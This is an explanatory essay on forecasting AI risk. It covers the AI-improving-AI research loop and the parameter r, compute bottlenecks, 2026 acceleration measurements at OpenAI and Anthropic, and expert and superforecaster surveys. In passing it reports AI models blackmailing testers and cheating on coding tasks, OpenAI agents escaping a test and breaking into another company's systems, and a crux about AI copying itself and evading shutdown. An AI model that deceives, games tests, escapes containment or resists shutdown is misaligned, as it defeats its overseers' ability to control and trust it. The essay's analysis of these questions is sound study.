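The forecasts may have failed because people acted on them, a possibility Jedlička raised about AI. The outcome alone cannot show whether a warning prevented a disaster or was a false alarm, so the evidence has to come from timing and from comparing places where people acted on the danger with places where they did not.

The timing mostly suggests that something other than the warnings averted catastrophe. The population growth rate peaked five years before *The Population Bomb* and only three years after the doomsday article, which is very little time for an article to change how many children people have worldwide. India imported 18,000 tonnes of high-yield wheat seed in 1966, after a drought and two years before Ehrlich's book. But most of the fall in fertility came later, so the warnings could still have contributed to it.

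The forecasts reached people in power. The Week reports that a witness from the chemical industry cited the doomsday article to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as an argument for pesticides. The article also came up in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court in 1971. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced China's one-child policy partly to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had learned of European work on population control inspired by the 1972 warning *The Limits to Growth*.

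The fact that a government passed a law does not show that the law reduced births, though. Chinese fertility fell from nearly six children per woman to under three during the 1970s, before the one-child policy began, although an earlier government campaign for later marriage and smaller families contributed to that fall. Spears thinks birth rates in China and India would probably have fallen without the coercive programmes, and he notes that birth rates have been falling almost everywhere.

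The clearest evidence that voluntary programmes can lower fertility, even in a poor farming community, comes from Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh. From 1977, health workers brought contraceptives and basic care to women's homes in about half of its 141 villages. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found in 2007 that fertility in those villages was about 15% lower than in the others by 1982, and that the gap lasted until at least 1996.

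If fear of overpopulation had led every country to run a programme as effective as Matlab's, a 15% cut from five children per woman would have been about 0.75 of a child. World fertility fell by about 2.7 children per woman. As a rough estimate on these generous assumptions, the warnings would explain a little over a quarter of the decline. China's much more forceful policies might raise that share, while the programmes that governments started for the sake of women's health would lower it.

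## How fast the AI research loop runs

People who model AI research often use an equation much like von Foerster's, with AI systems in place of people. Better software lets the same chips run more AI systems that do research, and these then improve the software again. In 2026, AI companies and outside groups measured several parts of this loop while it was running. Some results concern the onset, which is the date when AI starts doing most of the research. Others concern the pace, or the direction, which is whether each doubling then comes faster or more slowly than the one before.

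### How one number sets the direction

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and cumulative effort is all the research ever put into the software. If efficiency rises 64-fold (six doublings) while cumulative effort rises 16-fold (four doublings), *r* is 1.5.

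Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Every time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy ideas go first, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Twice the workforce needs

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long to do it. At an *r* of 0.5, the next doubling takes four times the work, so it takes twice as long. At 1, work and workforce both double and the time stays the same. At 2, the next doubling takes only 1.41 times the work, so it takes 71% as long.

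| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months | Longest first doubling that fits ten into a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 511 years | 9 hours |
| 1 | 100% | 5 years | 5 weeks |
| 1.2 | 89% | 3.1 years | 8 weeks |
| 2 | 71% | 1.7 years | 16 weeks |

The value of *r* determines whether successive doublings of software efficiency get shorter or longer, but the length of the first doubling sets the scale for all the others. A loop with an *r* of 0.5 and a first doubling of one week slows down, yet efficiency still grows 32-fold in 31 weeks. A loop with an *r* of 2 accelerates, but if its first doubling takes five years, it needs 14 years to produce the same growth.

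The number *r* resembles the reactor's multiplication factor *k*, except that software keeps improving when *r* is below 1, though more and more slowly, whereas a chain reaction dies out when *k* is below 1. If *r* stayed above 1 forever, efficiency would become infinite on a definite date, as in the doomsday curve. So *r* must eventually fall, and a forecaster has to judge how many doublings will come first.

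### Estimates of a software intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considered what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research. They call the possible result a software intelligence explosion because it would need no new chips. They concluded from past research that the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. In computer vision, the field with the best data, *r* was about 1.4, which would make each doubling take 82% as long as the one before.

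That figure comes from human researchers, who also had more computing power for experiments every year. If the extra computing power caused some of the progress, the *r* for research effort alone is lower. But better software also makes each AI researcher more capable, which a simple count of researchers leaves out.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) deals with this uncertainty by trying values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread these values evenly on a log scale, which gives a median of 1.2 and about a 58% chance that *r* is above 1. They also assumed that software progress would start at 2 to 32 times its recent speed when AI took over the research, and that there is a limit to how efficient software can become. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year,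 and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would happen in one.

AI research could make three years of progress in one year without an *r* above 1. Suppose software efficiency now doubles twice a year, and AI makes research eight times as fast at the start. With an *r* of 0.8, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, but software would still double about eight times in the first year. The loop can therefore move too fast for regulators for a year or more, even as it slows down.

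MacAskill reads this research as pointing to three to five years of AI progress in one year, with a 10–20% chance of much more. If a company tested its best AI every twelve weeks, there would then be as much progress between tests as there now is in 36 to 60 weeks. That would make lessons from the previous test less reliable, but it is far from the overnight transformation Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008. These numbers are largely judgements, because nobody had observed AI doing all the research when Davidson and Houlden chose their ranges.

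### Whether computing power would hold the loop back

An automated AI researcher needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments. If the number of automated researchers grew a thousandfold while the chips for experiments stayed the same, most of the researchers might have to wait. Some economists and human AI researchers therefore doubt that software could improve explosively without more chips. Others reply that researchers who think harder can choose better experiments, or learn the same thing from smaller ones.

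Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thinking can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and below 1 the scarce input limits the total. Suppose both inputs matter equally at first, and AI then multiplies the thinking a thousandfold while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, research effort rises about 266-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it roughly doubles, and no amount of extra thinking could raise it further than that.

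In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible when *r* is above 1, as before. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion would require each proportional improvement to become easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion.

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough to allow an intelligence explosion.

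But AI models also grew, and researchers may learn little about a large model from an experiment on a small one. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments the size of the newest models instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The two results differ because a unit of computing became cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment the size of the newest models became more expensive.

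The data are too limited to show which calculation is right. There were only 27 yearly observations, and the companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training. Under that assumption, the number of full-sized experiments never changes, so they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong.

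In July 2026 Whitfill and his colleague Tom Cunningham returned to the question in a research note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The note, METR (2026), introduces a paper they wrote with seven other economists. They discuss several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data and of chips for training and experiments. AI might also become good at research without becoming better at much else. They do not find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is the central link in the loop.

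Company records do not settle the question either. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report, the company's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. They were also using AI much more to write code, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had grown a great deal too. The company says computing power limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. These figures give some evidence of the direction of change, but they cannot show whether better AI would have raised the number of experiments without more chips.

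Research can speed up even under a severe bottleneck. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, it runs at up to twice its old speed, and companies keep buying chips. A shortage of computing power could therefore prevent an explosion and still leave people with half the time they expected.

### When the loop begins

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from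 13% to 35%.

The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI acknowledged that researchers may also have changed which tasks they handed over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For example, if a quarter of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are writing code to run finished models, the average success rate is 38.5%. If monitoring rises to half of the tasks, the average rises to 52% without the agents getting any better.

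People also supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that, for GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

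These results mainly concern when the loop begins, and that date depends on what counts as doing most of the work. Agents at OpenAI overtook people in running time around June 2026, and in mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. But the loop had barely begun in November if the measure is ideas. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and in the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

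Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, according to Anthropic figures reported by Infobae. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured tasks entirely by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI has yet designed and developed its own successor, and that this is not inevitable but could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

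OpenAI classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the safety report that Zvi quotes. OpenAI defines that level roughly as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from such an engineer using a 2024 model.

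A rising success rate is still weak evidence about the pace of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps people by picking the apples within easy reach. If people would soon have picked those anyway, the robot saves them some time but does not get them to the top of the tree. Progress then depends on the tasks left to researchers, which take up more and more of their day. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agents' work.

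### Choosing experiments and having ideas

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one of the skills that agents are thought to lack in *TasteVal*. They gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, the same one for every model, wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, an advanced AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts also tried the problems, at least two on each, and the best human attempt on each problem was the standard for comparison.

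The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experiments as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed 43% of the computing power for experiments to reach their score. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert's. If a shortage of computing power for experiments limits research, this skill directly eases it, so the result bears on both the pace of research and the dispute over bottlenecks.

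Sherburn and Jaffe's data also show how much a measured pace can depend on the choice of scale. Measured by efficiency, the best models have doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Measured by final score, they doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Doubling every three months means 16-fold growth in a year, while doubling every 14.6 months means 77% growth. One likely reason for the difference is that extra experiments add little near the end of an attempt, so a slightly higher score can correspond to a great deal more computing power. Efficiency is the more relevant scale for forecasting the loop, but it makes small gains in score look large.

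TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test how well the model chooses one. Infobae reports that researchers at OpenAI said agents still lack good research judgement and produce "AI slop", poor work that people have to check closely before building on it.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The article also lists planning experiments among the agents' weaknesses, which seems to conflict with TasteVal. This may be because TasteVal's problems come ready-made, while a company's researchers have to judge an experiment by how much it helps a larger project.

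These complaints suggest that full automation had not begun at OpenAI by the autumn of 2026. They come from researchers at one company, who may be reluctant to rate AI above themselves, so they are only a rough guide to what agents can do. They are also weak evidence about how fast research would go once full automation began, because a company whose agents do all the engineering can test its researchers' ideas much faster, even if the agents never have a good idea themselves.

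### Two years of progress in one

METR made the most direct measurement of pace in 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, it examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed the company's staff. It found that the ability of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks was growing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic made as much progress on these tests in one year as in the previous two.

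METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it calls that share very uncertain. If progress rose to 1.9 times its earlier rate and AI explains 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. The Indian Express reports that this help came mainly from AI assisting human researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

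Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) also sets out METR's reasons to doubt the figure. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look fast. METR's own range, which allows for more than statistical error, is 1.3 to 3. Anthropic, which was entitled to remove confidential information from the report, deleted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

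The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. An earlier Anthropic document had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released, so anyone looking only at public models would have underestimated the pace.

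In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because a speedup for one person can differ from the speedup for the company. The higher and lower estimates could both be roughly right. If AI makes 52% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes 1.9 times as fast.

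OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, a question that makes exaggeration harder. The median answer was 40% of the team's staff. A team that does as much work with agents and 60% of its people as it would with everyone and no agents gets about 1.7 times as much from each person. That figure still rests on guesses by the people who use the agents, but it is much closer to METR's estimate than to 12.

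Progress at OpenAI has accelerated less on a similar index. Its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The more recent rate is only 17% higher, but the two periods overlap, so the comparison could hide some of the acceleration.

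AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability since 2023. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They brought a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. If people invented that method, the loop didn't cause the jump, and estimates of the loop's pace based on the overall trend have to subtract it.

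None of these measurements gives a value for *r*. Progress speeds up as AI takes over a growing share of research, even if *r* is below 1, but that source of acceleration runs out once AI does all of it. To tell whether *r* is above or below 1, researchers would have to see whether progress keeps accelerating after that point, or compare each gain in efficiency with the effort behind it. METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, chips and data, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in this conclusion. The 2026 evidence is therefore stronger on the pace of progress before full automation than on whether the loop would keep accelerating afterwards.

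### What a faster loop does to a forecast

Suppose that "fast" means at least three years of AI progress within one year, and that a reader gave this a 30% chance at the start of 2026. The reader thinks METR's result was 2.5 times as likely if the loop will be fast as if it won't. OpenAI's finding that people still supply most of the important ideas is slight evidence against a fast loop, and the reader gives it a ratio of 0.8. Multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 by 2.5 and 0.8 gives 6 to 7, or about 46%. Someone who distrusts the censored METR report would use a smaller multiplier for it and change their estimate less.

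The effect of those 16 points on a forecast of catastrophe depends on the two-branch formula from earlier, which weights the chance of catastrophe in the fast and slow cases. A reader who thinks pace matters a great deal might put that chance at 60% if the loop is fast and 10% if it is slow:

before: 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 25%

after: 0.46 × 0.60 + 0.54 × 0.10 = 33%

A reader closer to Yudkowsky and Soares might say 97% and 93%:

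before: 0.30 × 0.97 + 0.70 × 0.93 = 94.2%

after: 0.46 × 0.97 + 0.54 × 0.93 = 94.8%

The first reader has good reason to follow every new measurement of the loop. The second would learn more from evidence about whether people can use the time a slow loop gives them, and some of that evidence also appeared in 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the call, but that President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it. METR kept investigating Anthropic for almost seven weeks after Amodei's appeal and found that the company's models were improving at twice their earlier rate.

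OpenAI published figures on the effect of restricting a single model. On 7 August it found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and required staff to run it in more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost, so the total used for that training hardly changed. OpenAI restricted the model it was most worried about within days, but the rest of its research continued at almost the same speed.

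If the second reader concluded from evidence of this kind that companies and governments could manage a slow loop better than expected, and lowered the chance of catastrophe in the slow case from 93% to 80%, the overall forecast would drop from 95% to 88%. That drop is about ten times as large as the change from all the year's measurements of pace.

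## How forecasters separate whether from when

Well-known estimates of the danger from AI often come without a time frame. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10–25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton added that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Without a time frame, the same probability can mean very different annual risks. A 20% chance of catastrophe within four years is a risk of about 5% a year, while a 20% chance within a thousand years is about one in 4,500 a year.

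An undated forecast also has no day on which it fails. Some critics think this is reason enough to give it little weight.

### Forecasts that never come due

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that nobody can test the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. They accept that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an actual hostile superintelligence, but they want a theory that also predicts something about earlier systems, so that people can check it in time.

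Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing AI models, including some that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks, and attribute this behaviour to "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail and cheat, so human-like drives explain the behaviour at least as well. They also object that friendly behaviour never counts against the theory, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies train AI to seem friendly. They compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

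The cookie comparison relies on people's long experience of eating their colleagues' baking, which has rarely been poisonous. Nobody has similar experience with AI that could overpower humanity. Barnett and colleagues are right about the list, though. Suppose the alien-drives theory gives a 90% chance that some models will cheat on coding tasks, and the human-drives theory gives 80%. Someone who thought the theories equally likely should raise the alien one only from 50% to 53% after seeing a model cheat.

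One reader replied in a comment on the essay that some dangers may not appear, or may be trivial to counter, until AI is very capable. That would explain why today's models show so little sign of them. But if weak models' good behaviour is discounted for this reason, their bad behaviour can't be strong evidence for the theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares think slow progress wouldn't save AI developers. They compare developers to people who enslave young dragons and will be roasted when the dragons mature, however fast the dragons grow. Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the speed of a dragon's growth affects its keepers' safety. They prefer to look at real AI, which developers made far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing models, noticing problems and fixing them. This record is good evidence that correction works on systems too weak to resist it, but Yudkowsky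 and Soares don't deny that.

Forecasters who give dates can still defend a failed forecast by saying they were right but early, as Ehrlich did about famine. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts often did this, based on forecasts he had collected from 284 of them over almost two decades. Some who had expected Canada to break up, for example, maintained that it still would.

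A forecaster whose predicted catastrophe hasn't happened yet may still be right, but each year without it is evidence that the yearly risk is lower, as with nuclear war. Someone who at first thought a country's yearly chance of breaking up was equally likely to be 10% or 1% should, after ten years without a breakup, put the probability that the 10% figure is correct at only 28%, and after twenty years at 13%.

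This doesn't apply to a forecast of what will happen if someone builds superintelligence, because years in which nobody builds it are not evidence about what would happen if someone did.

### Tests that need no date

The distinction between easy and hard calls answers part of the objection, since a forecast is not flawed just because it lacks a date. But there has been no earlier superintelligence to check the theory against, so a test would have to use something the theory implies about weaker AI.

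Forecasters can tie such predictions to levels of ability instead of years. For example, they could predict that once AI can do a week of a programmer's work unaided, each new generation of models will hide some harmful behaviour that its training was meant to remove. Suppose a pessimistic theory gives this an 80% chance in each generation and an optimistic theory gives it 40%. A reader who starts with equal confidence in both and treats the generations as independent would update as follows.

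| Generations out of five that hide harmful behaviour | Resulting confidence in the pessimistic theory |
|---|---|
| Five | 97% |
| Three | 47% |
| None | 0.4% |

The five generations could take two years or twenty. The test works only if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as hiding harmful behaviour, because otherwise each side could explain any result afterwards.

A dated forecast should include intermediate predictions. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but the author wishes Anthropic had defined the prediction better and said what should happen before then. The article tries to do both, and concludes that the prediction is unlikely to come true.

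*AI 2027* offers more to check because it is a detailed story with dates. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the method, which is to write down a concrete path, wait, see whether events are roughly following it, and then estimate how fast they are moving along it. This separates the direction of events from their speed. In August 2026, the project judged that events were roughly on the path, at 70–90% of the predicted pace. It also counted some misses, including that China did not appear to have consolidated its AI companies' projects and that one survey showed no rise in public attention to AI.

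These checks cover only the part of the scenario before AI becomes uncontrollable. A correct prediction about how well AI writes code supports the rest of the scenario only as far as both follow from the same assumptions. People could also keep control after coding is automated, so even a perfect match up to that point would be little evidence about how the scenario ends.

### Twenty-two forecasters and eight weeks

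In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

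For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, argued in writing and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31. The institute found that by the end each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
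|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force in events | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Eight weeks of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the arguments. Those three evidently thought people could still respond in time.

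The question about the next thousand years, on which the forecasters seem nearly to agree, covered more outcomes and a longer period than the question about existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. The thousand-year question also counted AI halving the world's population or reducing average well-being below 4 out of 10, and people could recover from either.

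A calculation shows how much the extra time could explain. If the hazard were constant, a 30% chance within 1,000 years would give the following chance for the 77 years from 2023 to 2100:

1 − 0.7^(77/1,000) ≈ 2.7%

That is more than twenty times the sceptics' 0.12%. The milder outcomes could account for part of the difference. If only a fifth of the 30% were existential catastrophes, the chance by 2100 would be about 0.5%, still four times the sceptics' figure, so they must also have expected the danger to grow after 2100. The concerned group expected the opposite. If one person held that group's median views, the yearly risk before 2100 would be at least nine times the average afterwards.

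Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, concluded that both groups were worried about AI but disagreed strongly about when the danger would come (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The groups agreed almost exactly on how likely very capable AI was by 2100, but differed by four centuries on when AI would displace humans as the main force in events. Much of their disagreement about timing therefore concerned what happens after capable AI arrives. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

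Pace is central to the sceptics' low estimate because they started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and thought humanity's prospects would be grim once AI was much more capable than people. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. More accurate dates would not settle any of these disagreements.

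The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the study cannot show how common either view is. It is better evidence about why people who have studied the subject still disagree.

### Why near-term evidence moved so few people

The institute's best near-term crux between the groups was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

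Karger said that such a finding would still raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, from about 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so the increase they expected from it on average was less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A question can look like a weak crux simply because one side is almost sure of the answer.

Later, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. That incident doesn't settle the question, which also requires AI to be able to copy itself and evade shutdown. But the sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, and the incident is closer to that kind of evidence than an argument would be.

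AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes. The concerned group gave more weight to how well alignment research was going and to whether major powers would go to war, which might make governments invest more in AI. The sceptics gave more weight to new lethal technologies and AI that visibly sought power. Most measurements of the pace of AI research would therefore have done little to reduce the two groups' disagreement, even if the measurements changed when both groups expected powerful AI.

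### The persuasion tournament's estimates by date

In the larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about dangers to humanity over several time horizons. Hadshar gives their median estimates for catastrophe caused by AI, meaning the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and for extinction caused by AI, meaning a population below 5,000.

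| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Asking forecasters about several dates shows how they expected the risk of extinction to change over time. The superforecasters' answers imply a yearly risk almost five times as high in 2050–2100 as in 2030–2050, while the experts' answers imply that it falls by more than a quarter between the same periods.

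A survey after the tournament came closer to separating whether from when by having participants assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. This removes much of their disagreement about when AGI would arrive.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

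The experts' median estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' at first, six times when both groups assumed AGI, and little more than twice when the forecast period was also extended by a century. Much of the relative disagreement was therefore about timing. But because both groups raised their estimates, the gap grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points with the AGI assumption and was still 4 with the longer period. Both medians stayed far below 90%, even with AGI assumed and at least 130 years for the danger to appear.

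Nobody can check the estimates for 2100 yet, so the tournament encouraged careful answers by rewarding people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. That might reflect good judgement, but superforecasters are a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may just know each other's opinions.

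The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews shorter-term forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

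If AI is arriving sooner than the superforecasters thought, they should move towards their own estimate for a world with AGI by 2070, which is a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Correcting the date alone would roughly quadruple their estimate but leave it far below the concerned group's 20%. AGI much earlier than 2070 might raise the estimate further, since it would leave more years for harm and less time to prepare.

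Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical forecaster in each did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. People's accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so those who forecast the next three years more accurately do not, so far, favour either side of the dispute about 2100.

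### Slow and rapid progress in newer panels

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI. Panellists also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Over nine months, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, who moved about twice as far and ended closer to the experts.

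A survey in May and June 2026 asked directly how much faster progress would add to the danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts gave these median chances of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

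| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the risk is higher in the rapid scenario because policy and society have less time to adapt. By 2100 it is five times as high in that scenario, but only 8 percentage points higher. Someone who accepted the median forecast for each scenario and became 10 percentage points more confident in rapid progress would therefore raise their overall forecast by 0.8 points.

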